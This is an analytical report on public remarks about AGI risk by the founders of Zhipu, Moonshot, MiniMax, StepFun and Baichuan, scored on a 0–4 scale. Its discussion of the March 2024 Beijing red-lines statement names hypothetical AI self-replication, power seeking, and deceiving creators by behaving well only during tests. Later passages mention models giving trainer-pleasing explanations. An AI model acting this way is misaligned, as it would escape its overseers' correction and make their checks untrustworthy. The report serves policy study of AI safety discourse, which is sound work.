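# What the founders of Chinese AGI startups said in public about the risks of AGI, 2023 to 2025

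## The five companies, their founders and how to read their remarks

Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and Baichuan are Chinese start-ups that develop large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All five have said publicly that they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level. Some computer scientists in China and the West warn that humans could lose control of such systems or their successors, and that in the worst case humanity could go extinct. The five companies' founders know the technology first-hand and had a good deal to lose by frightening people about it, which makes their remarks on this danger between 2023 and 2025 of interest.

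*China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* (Triolo and Schaefer, 2024) counted roughly 50 Chinese companies developing models by June 2024. It placed seven start-ups at the centre of the field, these five plus 01.AI and ModelBest. Most of the seven had money from both venture capital funds and large technology companies. The founders invite comparison with these large incumbents, which include Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei.

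### The companies

Zhipu is the oldest of the five companies. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reports that it was established on 11 June 2019 and lists Tang Jie, Liu Debing and Zhang Peng among the people who control it. Tang is a co-founder and directs a research centre on foundation models at Tsinghua University, Liu is the chairman, and Zhang is the chief executive. Zhipu's backers include Alibaba and Tencent, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Challenger Zhipu Said to Weigh Shifting IPO to Hong Kong* (2025). The company says it began with the "bold idea" of pursuing AGI in China. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. TechNode's *Zhipu AI becomes the world's first public company centered on AGI* (2026) reported at the time that Tang, as chief scientist, was setting up a new research division in line with a long-term AGI roadmap. The company's English name is now Z.AI, according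 to its *Interim Results Announcement* (2026).

Yan Junjie left the computer-vision company SenseTime to start MiniMax in Shanghai. The company was registered in December 2021, according to the AI newsletter Turing Post, but dates its own founding to early 2022. The game studio miHoYo and the fund Yunqi Capital were early backers. When MiniMax listed in January 2026, Alibaba held 13.7 per cent, miHoYo 6.4 and Tencent 2.6, according to Yicai Global's *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public*, though Yan kept control through shares that carry ten votes each. A company profile reprinted in Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Files for Hong Kong IPO* (2025) gives MiniMax's aim as "advancing the frontiers of AI towards AGI" and its motto as "Intelligence with Everyone".

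The other three date from the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Yang Zhilin, who had done research at Google Brain, founded Moonshot in Beijing with AGI as its stated purpose. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, and its best-known investor is Alibaba. Wang Xiaochuan, the former head of the search company Sogou, founded Baichuan, also in Beijing, and raised money from Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. Wang has tied AGI to medicine and treats the creation of an artificial doctor as the test of success. Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft vice-president, founded StepFun in Shanghai. Its backers include Tencent and a state-owned Shanghai investment fund. Jiang has set out a sequence of model types that starts with text-only models, progresses to models of the physical world and ends with AGI.

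Alibaba and Tencent are part-owners of several of the start-ups they compete with. Because the start-ups and incumbents share investors, customers and regulators, any difference in tone between them would be harder to explain by those factors alone.

### The terms

The founders do not all mean the same thing by AGI. MiniMax describes it as AI that performs the full range of human intellectual tasks, while Wang's standard, an AI doctor, is narrower and more practical. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that surpasses humans in all or nearly all intellectual tasks. AGI and superintelligence come up together because a system that does intellectual work at human level could presumably also do AI research, and so help build a more capable one.

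Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further, often on human judgements of its answers, so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. People in Chinese companies often use the word (对齐) only for this second stage. That training depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Once a model produces plans or code that its supervisors cannot check, their approval is no longer good evidence that the model is doing what they want. The problem of aligning systems more capable than their human supervisors is called superalignment. A founder who says that the company "does alignment" may therefore mean a routine production step or work on an unsolved scientific problem.

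Loss of control (失控) is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system. The official Chinese watchword "controllable" (可控) is usually not a sign of worry about this. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, points out in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the word may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

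Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. A software agent that ignores a stop command for an hour on one company's servers is out of control, but the loss of control is too brief and limited to count as catastrophic.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The phrase 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*) covers both AI safety and AI security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), distinguishes the two by the direction of the harm. Safety concerns harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns harm that threats in the surroundings may do to the system. Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, wants engineers to use a different word, 安保, for security. Founders speaking between 2023 and 2025 did not have a settled distinction like this.

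The invented sentence 我们必须先解决大模型的安全问题 ("We must first solve the *anquan* problem of large models") could mean three things. If *anquan* means safety, the speaker fears that the models may hurt people, perhaps by pursuing goals that nobody gave them, and is calling for alignment research or even for delay. If it means security, the speaker fears that someone might steal a model or poison its training data, and is calling for better protection against such attacks. TheHTML-free third meaning is compliance with content rules. *AI Safety in China* (2025), by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance, records that the standards committee TC260 published a technical document in February 2024 for assessing the *anquan* of generative AI, which covers discrimination, commercial violations and content that violates "core socialist values". A founder with that document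 in mind would be promising that the chatbot will not get the company into trouble with the regulator.

The word 安全 can mean "safety" or "security", and translators have chosen differently. DigiChina's translation, *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019), uses "security" throughout its title and headings. The official English text of the Communist Party's Third Plenum in 2024 uses "safety". The bilingual text of a speech by China's leader, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026), translates 安全 as "security" in one place, "secure" in another, and "safety and security" in a third. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) uses "AI safety/security" wherever the meaning is unclear, which is honest but leaves the reader to work out what the speaker was worried about.

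Only the context can show which meaning a founder intends. A founder who goes on to talk about a model's intentions means safety, and one who goes on to talk about filing with the authorities probably means compliance. When the context doesn't help, it is more cautious to assume the most ordinary meaning, compliance, because Chinese AI companies must deal with content rules every week and have not yet had to deal with runaway superintelligence.

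### Scoring a remark

A scale from 0 to 4 makes remarks from different occasions comparable. The examples are invented.

| Score | What the speaker names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No risk | "AGI will make everyone more productive." |
| 1 | Content or legal compliance | "Our model meets every rule on content." |
| 2 | Misuse or social harm | "Fraudsters will use this, and some jobs will go." |
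| 3 | Alignment or loss of control | "We may not be able to stop a system that outthinks us." |
| 4 | Catastrophe for humanity | "This technology could end human civilisation." |

The score depends on the gravest harm the speaker treats as possible. Someone who mentions extinction only to laugh at it does not score 4, though the dismissal is worth recording. A mention of 安全 scores 1 if the context doesn't make its meaning clear. The scale measures only subject matter, so a throwaway line about the end of the world scores 4, while a careful account of why superalignment is hard scores 3, even though it may show far more thought.

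Each score should be read alongside three facts. The first is whether the speaker volunteered the remark or was answering a question, because speakers who are asked about extinction will usually say something about it. The second is whether the audience was Chinese or foreign. Premier Li Qiang, for instance, spoke of AI "red lines" at Davos in January 2024 in reply to a question and before a largely foreign audience, and both facts make his words weaker evidence of what he would choose to raise at home. The third is whether the speaker named any action, such as a test that a model must pass before release, a research team, a budget or a condition for stopping, rather than only calling for "the whole of society" to pay attention.

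### What one would expect founders to say

There are at least three plausible accounts of how an open AGI ambition affects talk of catastrophe, and they predict different things.

The first is that founders' beliefs about AGI shape what they say about it. A founder who thinks AGI is a few years off has reason to think about what happens next, whereas the head of an e-commerce group who regards AI as a better search box has much less reason to. If this is right, the founders should reach 3 and 4 more often than the incumbents. They should also do so unprompted and in front of Chinese audiences, and those who expect AGI soonest should sound the most worried.

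The founders' interests give reason to expect the opposite. Their companies need large sums from investors. Zhipu, for example, lost about 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 on revenue of 191 million. They also need official permission. Under rules of July 2023, developers of public chatbots must register them, give the internet regulator access before release, and obtain approval at both provincial and national level. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. A founder who spoke about the dangers of AGI would be warning investors and officials about the technology they are being asked to fund or approve. If these interests shape what founders say, their scores should be low and fall further as a listing approaches, and they should often answer questions about danger by talking about benefits or compliance.

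This argument is weaker than it looks. A founder who compares a product with the atom bomb is also telling investors that it is extremely powerful, and critics of Western AI companies have long suspected that the companies' warnings are a form of advertising. Yan's experience suggests otherwise, at least for the early years, because warning about the dangers of AGI has no sales value with investors who doubt that AGI is possible at all. Turing Post reports that investors at the first pitch meetings did not believe the talk of AGI, and that some called Yan a fraud.

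Alternatively, ambition may matter little, and founders may talk about catastrophe when the setting invites it, such as at a foreign summit on AI safety or in a university department where colleagues work on the problem. In March 2024, for example, a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, led by Chinese, American and Canadian computer scientists, agreed on five red lines for AI systems, including copying themselves without permission and seeking power. Official language may matter most. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's goals for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. That pressure applies to both incumbents and start-ups, so it could keep both quiet, or free both to speak once a senior leader has used such language. If this is right, remarks should cluster after official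 signals, and an incumbent's chief scientist with a university background should sound much like Tang Jie.

Five companies are too few for a clean test of why their founders say what they do about risk. Zhipu alone combines an AGI mission, close ties to Tsinghua and a signature on the international safety commitments made in Seoul in May 2024, and any of these could explain its leaders' remarks. The timing of remarks doesn't settle the question either. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group suggests in DigiChina that Chinese officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and took it up as the models approached the frontier. If so, a founder who speaks about risk after a minister does may be responding to the same progress rather than to the minister.

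### Official signals, 2023 to 2025

Eight dates give the remarks a background. Except where another source appears, they follow Concordia AI's two reviews.

- 1–2 November 2023. China signs the Bletchley Declaration at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Wu Zhaohui, then vice-minister of science and technology, stresses that AI must remain under human control.
- January 2024. Li Qiang, at Davos, speaks of red lines that AI must not cross and of human control.
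- March 2024. Foreign Minister Wang Yi, in an interview during the annual session of the legislature, includes human control and better interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its outputs) among China's aims for AI.
- 15–18 July 2024. The Third Plenum, a Party meeting that sets domestic policy for years ahead, calls for "instituting oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI".
- September 2024. TC260 publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework that names loss of control, as well as misuse in biology and cyberattacks.
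- November 2024. Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agree that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.
- January 2025. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, at Davos, compares AI safety measures to the brakes on a car and calls disorderly competition a "gray rhino", a probable danger with large effects.
- 26 July 2025. Li Qiang proposes a World AI Cooperation Organisation at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, in a speech that Geopolitechs (2025) summarises as a plea for wide access, joint innovation and joint governance. The conference also releases the plan that appears in full in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

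Only the first three came before June 2024, when several of the founders discussed safety together in Beijing, so the founders could not have been echoing the plenum, which came later. On 17 July 2026 Xi called for constantly refining measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). Arcesati believes this is Xi's first known use of the phrase about AI specifically, but she finds it unclear whether he was worried about alignment.

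## June 2024: four startup chiefs discuss AI safety on one Beijing stage

On 14 June 2024, the chief executives of four Chinese AI start-ups discussed the path to AGI on a panel in Beijing. They were Wang Xiaochuan of Baichuan, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Dahai of ModelBest, a start-up outside the five. Fortune (2024) names Baichuan, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax as the "four tigers" of Chinese AI. Neither MiniMax nor StepFun took part in the panel.

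All four men said something about safety, and they did so before the same host and audience on the same day. This makes the panel the nearest thing to a controlled comparison of founders' views, since differences in tone between separate interviews may simply reflect different interviewers.

### The host and the session

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research laboratory, hosted the event. Its yearly conference attracts so many leading researchers that people call it the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after China's New Year television show, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* (2023). BAAI also has close ties to the start-ups. *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools* (Jiang, 2024) reports that several researchers from its Wudao project, which produced China's first large language model, now lead their own companies.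 The 2024 audience was largely Chinese, though the speakers included the head of OpenAI's Sora video team. People stood in the aisles, according to Global Times' *CEOs of China's AI startups hail rapid development in domestic market* (2024).

This audience had heard about the dangers of AI before. China Policy reports that the 2023 conference focused particularly on risks and ethics, and that the speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who argues for more work on AI safety. BAAI was also a partner in the March 2024 meeting where participants agreed on red lines for AI systems, and its founding chairman and current chairman both took part, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). Zhang Peng signed the resulting statement, as did Li Hang of ByteDance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* calls the two signatures notable because neither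 man had previously expressed major concern about such risks, but adds that the statement did not commit their companies to any concrete measure.

This stage was one of the easiest places in China for a founder to talk about human extinction. A warning given here is therefore weak evidence of what the same founder would say to investors, while a bland answer is slightly more informative than it would be elsewhere.

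Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) reports that the four executives and BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, took part in a "Summit Dialogue" on the path to AGI. Wang probably moderated, since he alone represented the host, but Synced does not say so. The article lists the main topics as the technical direction of large models, the choice between open and closed development, and business models. Safety is not on that list, which suggests that it took up a small part of the session.

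Concordia AI, which recorded the four answers on safety, says they were given at the conference but doesn't name the session. It was likely the Summit Dialogue, which brought together the same four people. Because all four addressed safety, the moderator most likely asked the whole panel about it, so it isn't safe to assume that any of them raised the subject unprompted.

### What they said about prices

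A price war had broken out among Chinese model developers a few weeks earlier. Lim (2024) reported in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* that by 22 May ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu were all offering models very cheaply. Alibaba's cloud unit cut some prices by up to 97 per cent. The start-ups sold similar products, and at the conference all four chiefs talked about the cuts.

The four chiefs mostly welcomed the price cuts for large models. *LLM price war sees cream rise to top* (Cheng, 2024) reports Zhang saying that very cheap models would become infrastructure, like water and electricity. Wang expected more people to use large models and fewer companies to waste money training their own. Li thought the cuts were partly marketing, but expected prices to keep falling and called this healthy. Yang was less enthusiastic, telling the audience that Moonshot did not join price wars blindly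 and preferred to improve its model, as Global Times reported.

In remarks that Cheng quotes, Yang also said that AI did perhaps 1 per cent of the work in a typical workflow, and predicted that companies could avoid a price war once it did more of the work than people. This scores 0 on the remark scale, as does Zhang's comparison with water and electricity, because neither man names a risk. Both gave different kinds of answer when the subject was safety, so a founder's score depends heavily on the topic.

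### The four answers on safety

Concordia AI summarises each answer in a clause and quotes only one phrase, from Yang. It omits the question and the order of the speakers, and does not say whether anyone followed a warning with reassurance. The summary appears in a review of 2024 that uses the panel as evidence that company leaders "increasingly acknowledged frontier risks", meaning risks from the most advanced systems. A writer making that point has more reason to include a warning than any reassurance that followed it. The scores below are therefore provisional, and the last column shows what could change them.

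| Speaker | What he raised | Score | What could change the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Xiaochuan, Baichuan | AGI resembles nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction | 4 | Lower if he went on to dismiss the danger |
| Yang Zhilin, Moonshot | A model might possess its own intentions | 3 | 0 if he saw no danger in this |
| Li Dahai, ModelBest | Risks when models reach robots and end users | 2 | 1 if he meant content rules, 3 if he meant robots that people cannot stop |
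| Zhang Peng, Zhipu | His company's part in international safety commitments | 1 | 3 if he described the risks that the commitments address |

Wang's statement is the easiest to score, because human extinction is the most serious harm on the scale. His comparison of AGI to a nuclear bomb doesn't make clear how extinction would happen. The danger of a nuclear bomb comes from the people who might use it and the states that compete to build it, since the bomb has no aims of its own. Wang may have meant that people could use AGI to destroy one another, or that AGI could destroy people on its own initiative. Only the second is a loss of control, but both score 4 because the scale ranks harms by severity, regardless of cause.

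Wang's score would be the same even if he had added that good engineering could prevent the disaster, because he would still have treated it as possible. It would be lower only if he had dismissed the comparison as silly. That is unlikely, since Concordia AI wrote that he compared the two "in the potential for causing human extinction".

It is unclear whether Yang's answer named a risk. A model with its own intentions could pursue goals that nobody gave it, which is the central worry of alignment research. But an AGI developer might also want such a model, since software that forms its own plans could do more useful work. Concordia AI takes the remark as acknowledging a risk, which is the more natural reading in a discussion of safety and justifies a 3. For a 4, Yang would have had to say what such a model might do to humanity, and nothing in the summary suggests that he did.

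The word 安全 can mean safety or security, and Concordia AI's account of Li's answer keeps both senses by writing "safety/security risks". With robots, the risk could be an injury (safety) or a hacker taking control (security). For end users, it could be fraud, bad advice or a chatbot that breaks content rules. Most of these are ordinary harms to particular people, so a score of 2 fits best, although the scale's label for that level, "misuse or social harm", does not quite cover an accident with a robot. A robot that ignored an order to stop would technically be out of control, but Li would score 3 only if he had raised that possibility himself.

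Zhang's remarks are the hardest to score. He pointed out that Zhipu had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul the month before. It is unclear whether mentioning the commitments counts as raising the serious risks from advanced AI that they cover, so he scores 1 under the rule for unclear mentions of safety. The fit is loose, because level 1 is mainly about compliance with rules and the commitments are voluntary.

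This low score is surprising given Zhang's record. In March he had personally signed the red-lines statement, which lists power seeking and deception by AI systems among the things to prevent and would itself score at least 3. In Concordia AI's summary, he was also the only one of the four who named anything his company had done. Wang, whose answer scored highest, named no action. The panel gives no grounds for treating the scores as a measure of how seriously each company took safety, which would rank Baichuan first and Zhipu last.

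### How the press covered it

English-language reporters at the conference were more interested in business. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, quoted Wang, Yang and Zhang on the price war under a headline about the rapid development of the domestic market. Cheng, writing in the state-run China Daily six days after the panel, quoted all four chiefs on prices. Neither article mentions their views on safety. In Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, Jiang led with BAAI's new open-source models and American attempts to restrict China's access to advanced technology. Synced, which covers AI research, devoted most of a long article to BAAI's technical work. Its discussion of safety concerns Emu 3, a BAAI model that the academy planned to release gradually after safety evaluations.

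Surprisingly, none of these reports mentioned that a chief executive had compared his industry's goal with nuclear weapons in front of a full hall. One possible reason is that the exchange was short. Another is that reporters had come to cover the price war, which affected their readers immediately. State-run papers may also have been politically cautious, but there is no evidence of this in the articles, and the specialist press left out the remark too.

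Some people suspect that founders talk about catastrophe to advertise their technology. If Wang hoped that the comparison would make Baichuan's technology sound powerful, he got little publicity for it from these outlets. His motive remains unclear, since he could not have known what reporters would print, and investors in the hall heard him anyway. The limited coverage does suggest that the remark did him little harm, at least in the English-language press.

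### Why the answers differed

The four chiefs gave broadly similar answers on prices, but their scores on safety range from 1 to 4. Such a wide range among people on the same stage suggests that the setting alone doesn't determine how founders talk about catastrophe.

The scores could differ partly because the four men spoke on the same panel, where a speaker who follows a warning about human extinction has good reason to choose a different aspect of the subject. Li may have talked about robots because someone else had already covered extinction. Zhang was the only one of the four whose company had signed the Seoul commitments, so it was natural for him to bring them up whatever he privately feared. Separate interviews with the same question would be better evidence of what each man believed.

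An open ambition to build AGI was not enough to make a founder speak of catastrophe. Baichuan, Moonshot and Zhipu all had that ambition, and their chiefs scored 4, 3 and 1 respectively. Li, whose company is not among the five, scored 2, which is within that range, but a comparison group of one person gives no more than a hint. The panel included nobody from the large incumbents. Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, gave a separate talk at the same conference on large models as the dawn of general AI, according to Synced, so he did not face the panel's questions.

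Commercial pressure did not keep Wang Xiaochuan quiet either. His company needed investors and official approval as much as the others did, and it was competing with much larger companies that had just sharply cut their prices. Zhang's answer is closer to what one would expect under such pressure, because it presents safety as something his company already has under control.

Wang's comparison with nuclear bombs and human extinction went well beyond what the officials Li Qiang and Wang Yi had said in the first months of 2024, when they spoke of keeping AI under human control. Their statements may have made the general subject easier to raise.

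## Zhipu AI: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie on superintelligence and alignment

Zhipu's leaders used much stronger language about AI risk in statements they signed than in their own talks and interviews. Zhang Peng, the chief executive, and Tang Jie, the chief scientist, do most of the speaking. Zhang mainly addresses customers, investors and reporters. Tang, who is also a professor at Tsinghua University, where Zhipu began as a research spin-off, mainly addresses other researchers.

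### Tang's plan of 2023

Tang (2023) set out a ten-year plan in *大模型时代的认知智能* ("Cognitive Intelligence in the Age of Large Models"). The first year's task was to catch up with OpenAI. Original research would follow within three years, cooperation between people and AI within five, and AGI within ten. By the last stage, machines would make scientific discoveries on their own and have a rudimentary form of consciousness.

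The slides use 对齐 (alignment) in several senses, none of them about controlling a very capable system. "Align with OpenAI" (对齐OpenAI) means matching a competitor. "Intent alignment" is a step in building ChatGLM, Zhipu's chatbot, that teaches the model to produce correct content. In training VisualGLM, a model that reads images, alignment means matching a picture's features to the meaning of the accompanying text. The word 安全 appears in the three-year stage, in a list of qualities that generated content should have, next to "trustworthy", "reliable" and "explainable". This mention scores 1 on the remark scale. A closing list of research topics includes the "consciousness and values" of large models, which could refer to alignment. But the slides give no further detail, and the plan's first-year applications are in national security and ideology, so the values may well be political.

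### The red lines Zhang signed

Computer scientists and governance specialists met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page by the American safety research group FAR.AI, lists Zhang, with his Zhipu title, among the signatories of the resulting statement. That statement, *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes five limits on AI systems and describes the list as incomplete.

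- Autonomous replication or improvement. No system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The limit also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability. A system that has copied itself to other machines may survive an attempt to shut it down, and one that has improved itself is no longer the system that people tested.
- Power seeking. No system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence. The adverb matters, because even an ordinary trading program gains some influence when it makes money.
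- Help with weapons. No system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Here the danger comes from the users, and the system may be doing exactly what they ask.
- Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. This limit concerns attacks by the system itself, not help for human hackers.
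- Deception. No system should deceive its creators. This limit protects the other four, since developers check those by testing, and a deceptive system could behave well only during tests.

The statement, as quoted by Silicon UK, warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". It compares the task ahead with the coordination that helped avert nuclear war between the superpowers. A speaker who said this would score 4. Zhang had therefore signed an equally grave warning three months before Wang Xiaochuan compared AGI with nuclear bombs on the Beijing panel.

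A signature is in some ways better evidence than a speech. The exact wording is available in both English and Chinese, so readers don't have to rely on a reporter's summary. The dangers it names are too specific to be mistaken for content compliance. Someone asked to sign can also read the text first and decline. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, was among the executives who met the scientists on the second day, when they discussed existential risks. FAR.AI does not list him as a signatory. Perhaps nobody asked him to sign, but his case shows that an executive could meet the scientists without endorsing their statement.

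In other ways a signature is worse evidence. It doesn't show which of the five dangers Zhang takes most seriously, or whether he would have raised any of them himself. Signing was also easy, since it committed Zhipu to nothing. The signature shows that Zhang was willing to have his company's name next to a warning about human extinction, which few Chinese executives were in 2024, but it doesn't show how much he worries about extinction.

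Tang signed the statement from the next dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024. The statement describes AI safety as a "global public good" and proposes international institutions for AI emergencies, as well as research into ways of verifying the safety claims that developers and governments make. As the chief scientist of an AI company, Tang was endorsing outside checks on claims like his own company's.

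### One slide on superalignment

Between the two signatures, Tang gave an invited talk, *The ChatGLM's Road to AGI*, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. ICLR dates the talk to 9 May 2024. According to the abstract, the talk would cover the "opportunities, challenges, and risks of AGI" (Tang, 2024). A keynote abstract for the Web Conference, *Challenges Toward AGI and Its Impact to the Web* (2024), published four days later, contains almost the same sentence. This wording looks like stock text for conference organisers, so it is weak evidence that Tang had a particular danger in mind.

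The slides support this. Most of Tang's more than sixty slides cover Zhipu's models and how they work. Superintelligence comes up near the end, on a slide about future work that includes the words "SuperIntelligence and SuperAlignment" and the entries "AGI vs. ASI", "Super Alignment" and "AI Security". No slide explains what could go wrong with a superintelligent system or how anyone might align it. The talk names superalignment, which is just enough for a score of 3. Tang may have said more aloud than the slides contain.

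The slides also did not announce a research programme on superalignment. They name no team, budget, date or first problem to work on. Tang's closing summary of plans lists a new model, GLM-4.5, and two projects called GLM-OS and GLM-zero, but not superalignment. By contrast, when OpenAI set up a superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

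The research in the talk that matters most for safety is about the sudden appearance of new abilities as models grow. Tang and his colleagues related each ability to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. On tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, models of three sizes did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily. The slides write performance as f(L) when the loss L is below a threshold η, and as zero otherwise. Loss falls with model size N roughly as L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model, and N₀ and α are constants. The ability therefore appears only once N reaches N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α).

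If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, tests on a smaller model may give no warning about the next one. Watching the loss would help only if developers already knew the threshold for a given ability, and they would normally learn it by training a model that crosses it. This is a serious argument for caution in training larger models, but it is not in the slides, which present the result as an explanation of why large models work.

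Zhang had his own session at the conference. His abstract for *Zhipu GLM* presents the GLM-4 model through its benchmark results, its handling of long texts and its use of tools. A month later in Beijing, when the subject was safety, he mentioned the commitments Zhipu had signed in Seoul.

### Zhang's forecast for 2030

Zhang talked about superintelligence again on 30 September 2025, when Zhipu released its GLM-4.6 model. A week earlier, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had predicted that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade. Reuters' *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* (2025) reports that Zhang thought the concept too vague to give a specific date for. He said that reaching or exceeding human intelligence by 2030 might mean "surpassing humans in one or several aspects" while falling far short in many others.

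The reasoning is that intelligence consists of many abilities, and AI may surpass humans in some of them years before it does in others. If superintelligence means surpassing humans in nearly everything, Zhang was predicting that it would not exist by 2030. That forecast could explain why he didn't sound alarmed.

The Reuters report does not mention risk, so the remark scores 0. The rest covers overseas revenue, subscriptions and competition with OpenAI, and a short business story could easily have left out a comment on safety.

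Uneven progress is plausible, but an AI system could cross the red lines while remaining worse than people at many tasks. It could carry out a serious cyberattack without being able to run a household or write a good novel. A system that surpassed humans only at AI research could help build successors that lack its weaknesses. Zhang's forecast is about when AI will do nearly everything better than people, and dangerous systems could arrive well before that.

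### AGI-Next, two days after the listing

Song Jing (宋婧, 2026) reports that the chairman, Liu Debing, said in his speech at the Hong Kong listing on 8 January 2026 that the company's only goal was to make machines "think like humans". Two days later Zhipu and Tsinghua hosted AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing that Tang convened. The speakers included Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent.

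ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translates about half of the transcript. The panel's four topics were how AI companies' strategies were diverging, the next technical paradigm, AI agents, and China's chances of leading the field. Safety was not one of them, although the summit was about the road to AGI.

In his own talk, Tang said that computers can store and process far more than a person can, write programs whose logic is too complex for people to handle, and search faster. Together, he said, these abilities might produce "so-called superintelligence", which would perhaps exceed humans in certain areas. This is close to Zhang's view of the previous September. Tang mentioned the complexity of these programs only as a strength, but it is also what makes superalignment hard.

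Tang also supported research into machine self-awareness, by which he partly meant a model's ability to explain why it produced something and what its goals are. He added that AI might one day be conscious. True explanations of a model's outputs and goals would make it much easier to supervise, but a model that had learned to give whatever explanation its trainers liked would be harder to supervise than one that gave none. Tang did not discuss this difficulty in the translated part of the talk. That part scores 0, though the full transcript might contain something that would raise the score.

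The warning came from Zhang Bo, an elderly and much-respected Tsinghua computer scientist, who gave the closing speech. He said that people want AI to take on harder tasks but fear that it may surpass them and become a "subject" in its own right. He distinguished machines that act, machines that can bear responsibility and machines that have experiences, and said that people feared the last kind most. Company leaders might not need to think that far ahead, he said, but they did have to consider alignment and governance.

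Zhang Bo doubted that machines should copy humans, who can be greedy and deceptive, so he was not simply asking for more alignment work. He thought it was more important to govern researchers and users than the machines. Still, he treated machine consciousness as something to fear. Tang had presented it as a possible destination, and Tang's company had co-hosted the event where Zhang Bo spoke.

### Zhang and Tang after the summit

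Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* translates a long conversation between Zhang and Fang Sanwen, the founder of the Chinese investment site Xueqiu. The conversation probably took place in 2026, because Zhang says foreign social-media users rushed to a Chinese platform the year before, which fits the move from TikTok to Xiaohongshu in January 2025.

Zhang said that AGI had no authoritative definition, and mentioned one view that AI reaches it when it matches the average human across a range of abilities. He also described Zhipu's five levels of progress toward AGI: learning and compressing knowledge, reasoning, self-learning, rudimentary consciousness and full consciousness. He placed current models around the middle of the self-learning level. Levels defined by consciousness are a poor guide to danger, because a system could copy itself or resist being switched off without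 being aware of anything.

Fang came closest to the subject of risk when he asked about people's fear of losing their jobs. Zhang acknowledged "a real challenge", and said that humans had only had to deal with other humans and did not yet know how to live with AI. But he added that people had feared being replaced in earlier upheavals and had come through them. He concluded that AI "may not be an absolute crisis" and might even speed up human evolution. This scores 2, for the effect on jobs.

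Zhang's argument is weaker than it sounds, because it rests on earlier technologies and he had just said that AI confronts people with a situation they have never faced. If that is true, the fact that humanity survived the steam engine is rather weak evidence about AI. He also agreed that public debate had basically not gone beyond the nine objections that the mathematician Alan Turing answered in 1950. Those were mostly objections to the idea that machines could think. The closest to a safety concern was that the consequences would be too dreadful, and Turing did not think it substantial enough to need refuting. Zhang did not discuss the separate question of whether people could stop a thinking machine that pursued the wrong goal.

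Tang went further in an essay posted on X, which the Chinese technology outlet AI Frontline (AI前线) reprinted in late May 2026. He expected models to learn long tasks, such as hunting for software flaws around the clock, and to displace hackers and then programmers. He joked that one-person companies would give way to "none-person" companies. He defined AGI as the sum of humanity's collective intelligence, with the creativity to produce a theory like relativity. This is a far higher bar than matching an average human, and closer to what most people mean by superintelligence.

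Tang described the "endgame" as a model that trains itself by writing its own code, cleaning its own data, generating more data and learning from it. He suspected that Anthropic's Claude models might already have reached a basic version of this. The appeal of self-training was that it saves human labour and time.

Self-training comes close to crossing the first red line in the Beijing statement, which Zhang had signed two years earlier. That line rules out self-improvement without human approval and assistance. A company could comply by approving each training run and having its engineers take part. But the saving Tang described comes from taking people out of the work, so commercial pressure would push towards less human assistance. Tang had not signed the statement, and his essay does not mention it. He ended by saying that people must "start thinking seriously about how to regulate" the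 coming wave. He named no danger beyond disruption to work and business, so the essay also scores 2.

### Whether safety talk shrank as Zhipu went public

| Date | Speaker and occasion | What he raised or endorsed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tang, Chinese slides | Safe and trustworthy content | 1 |
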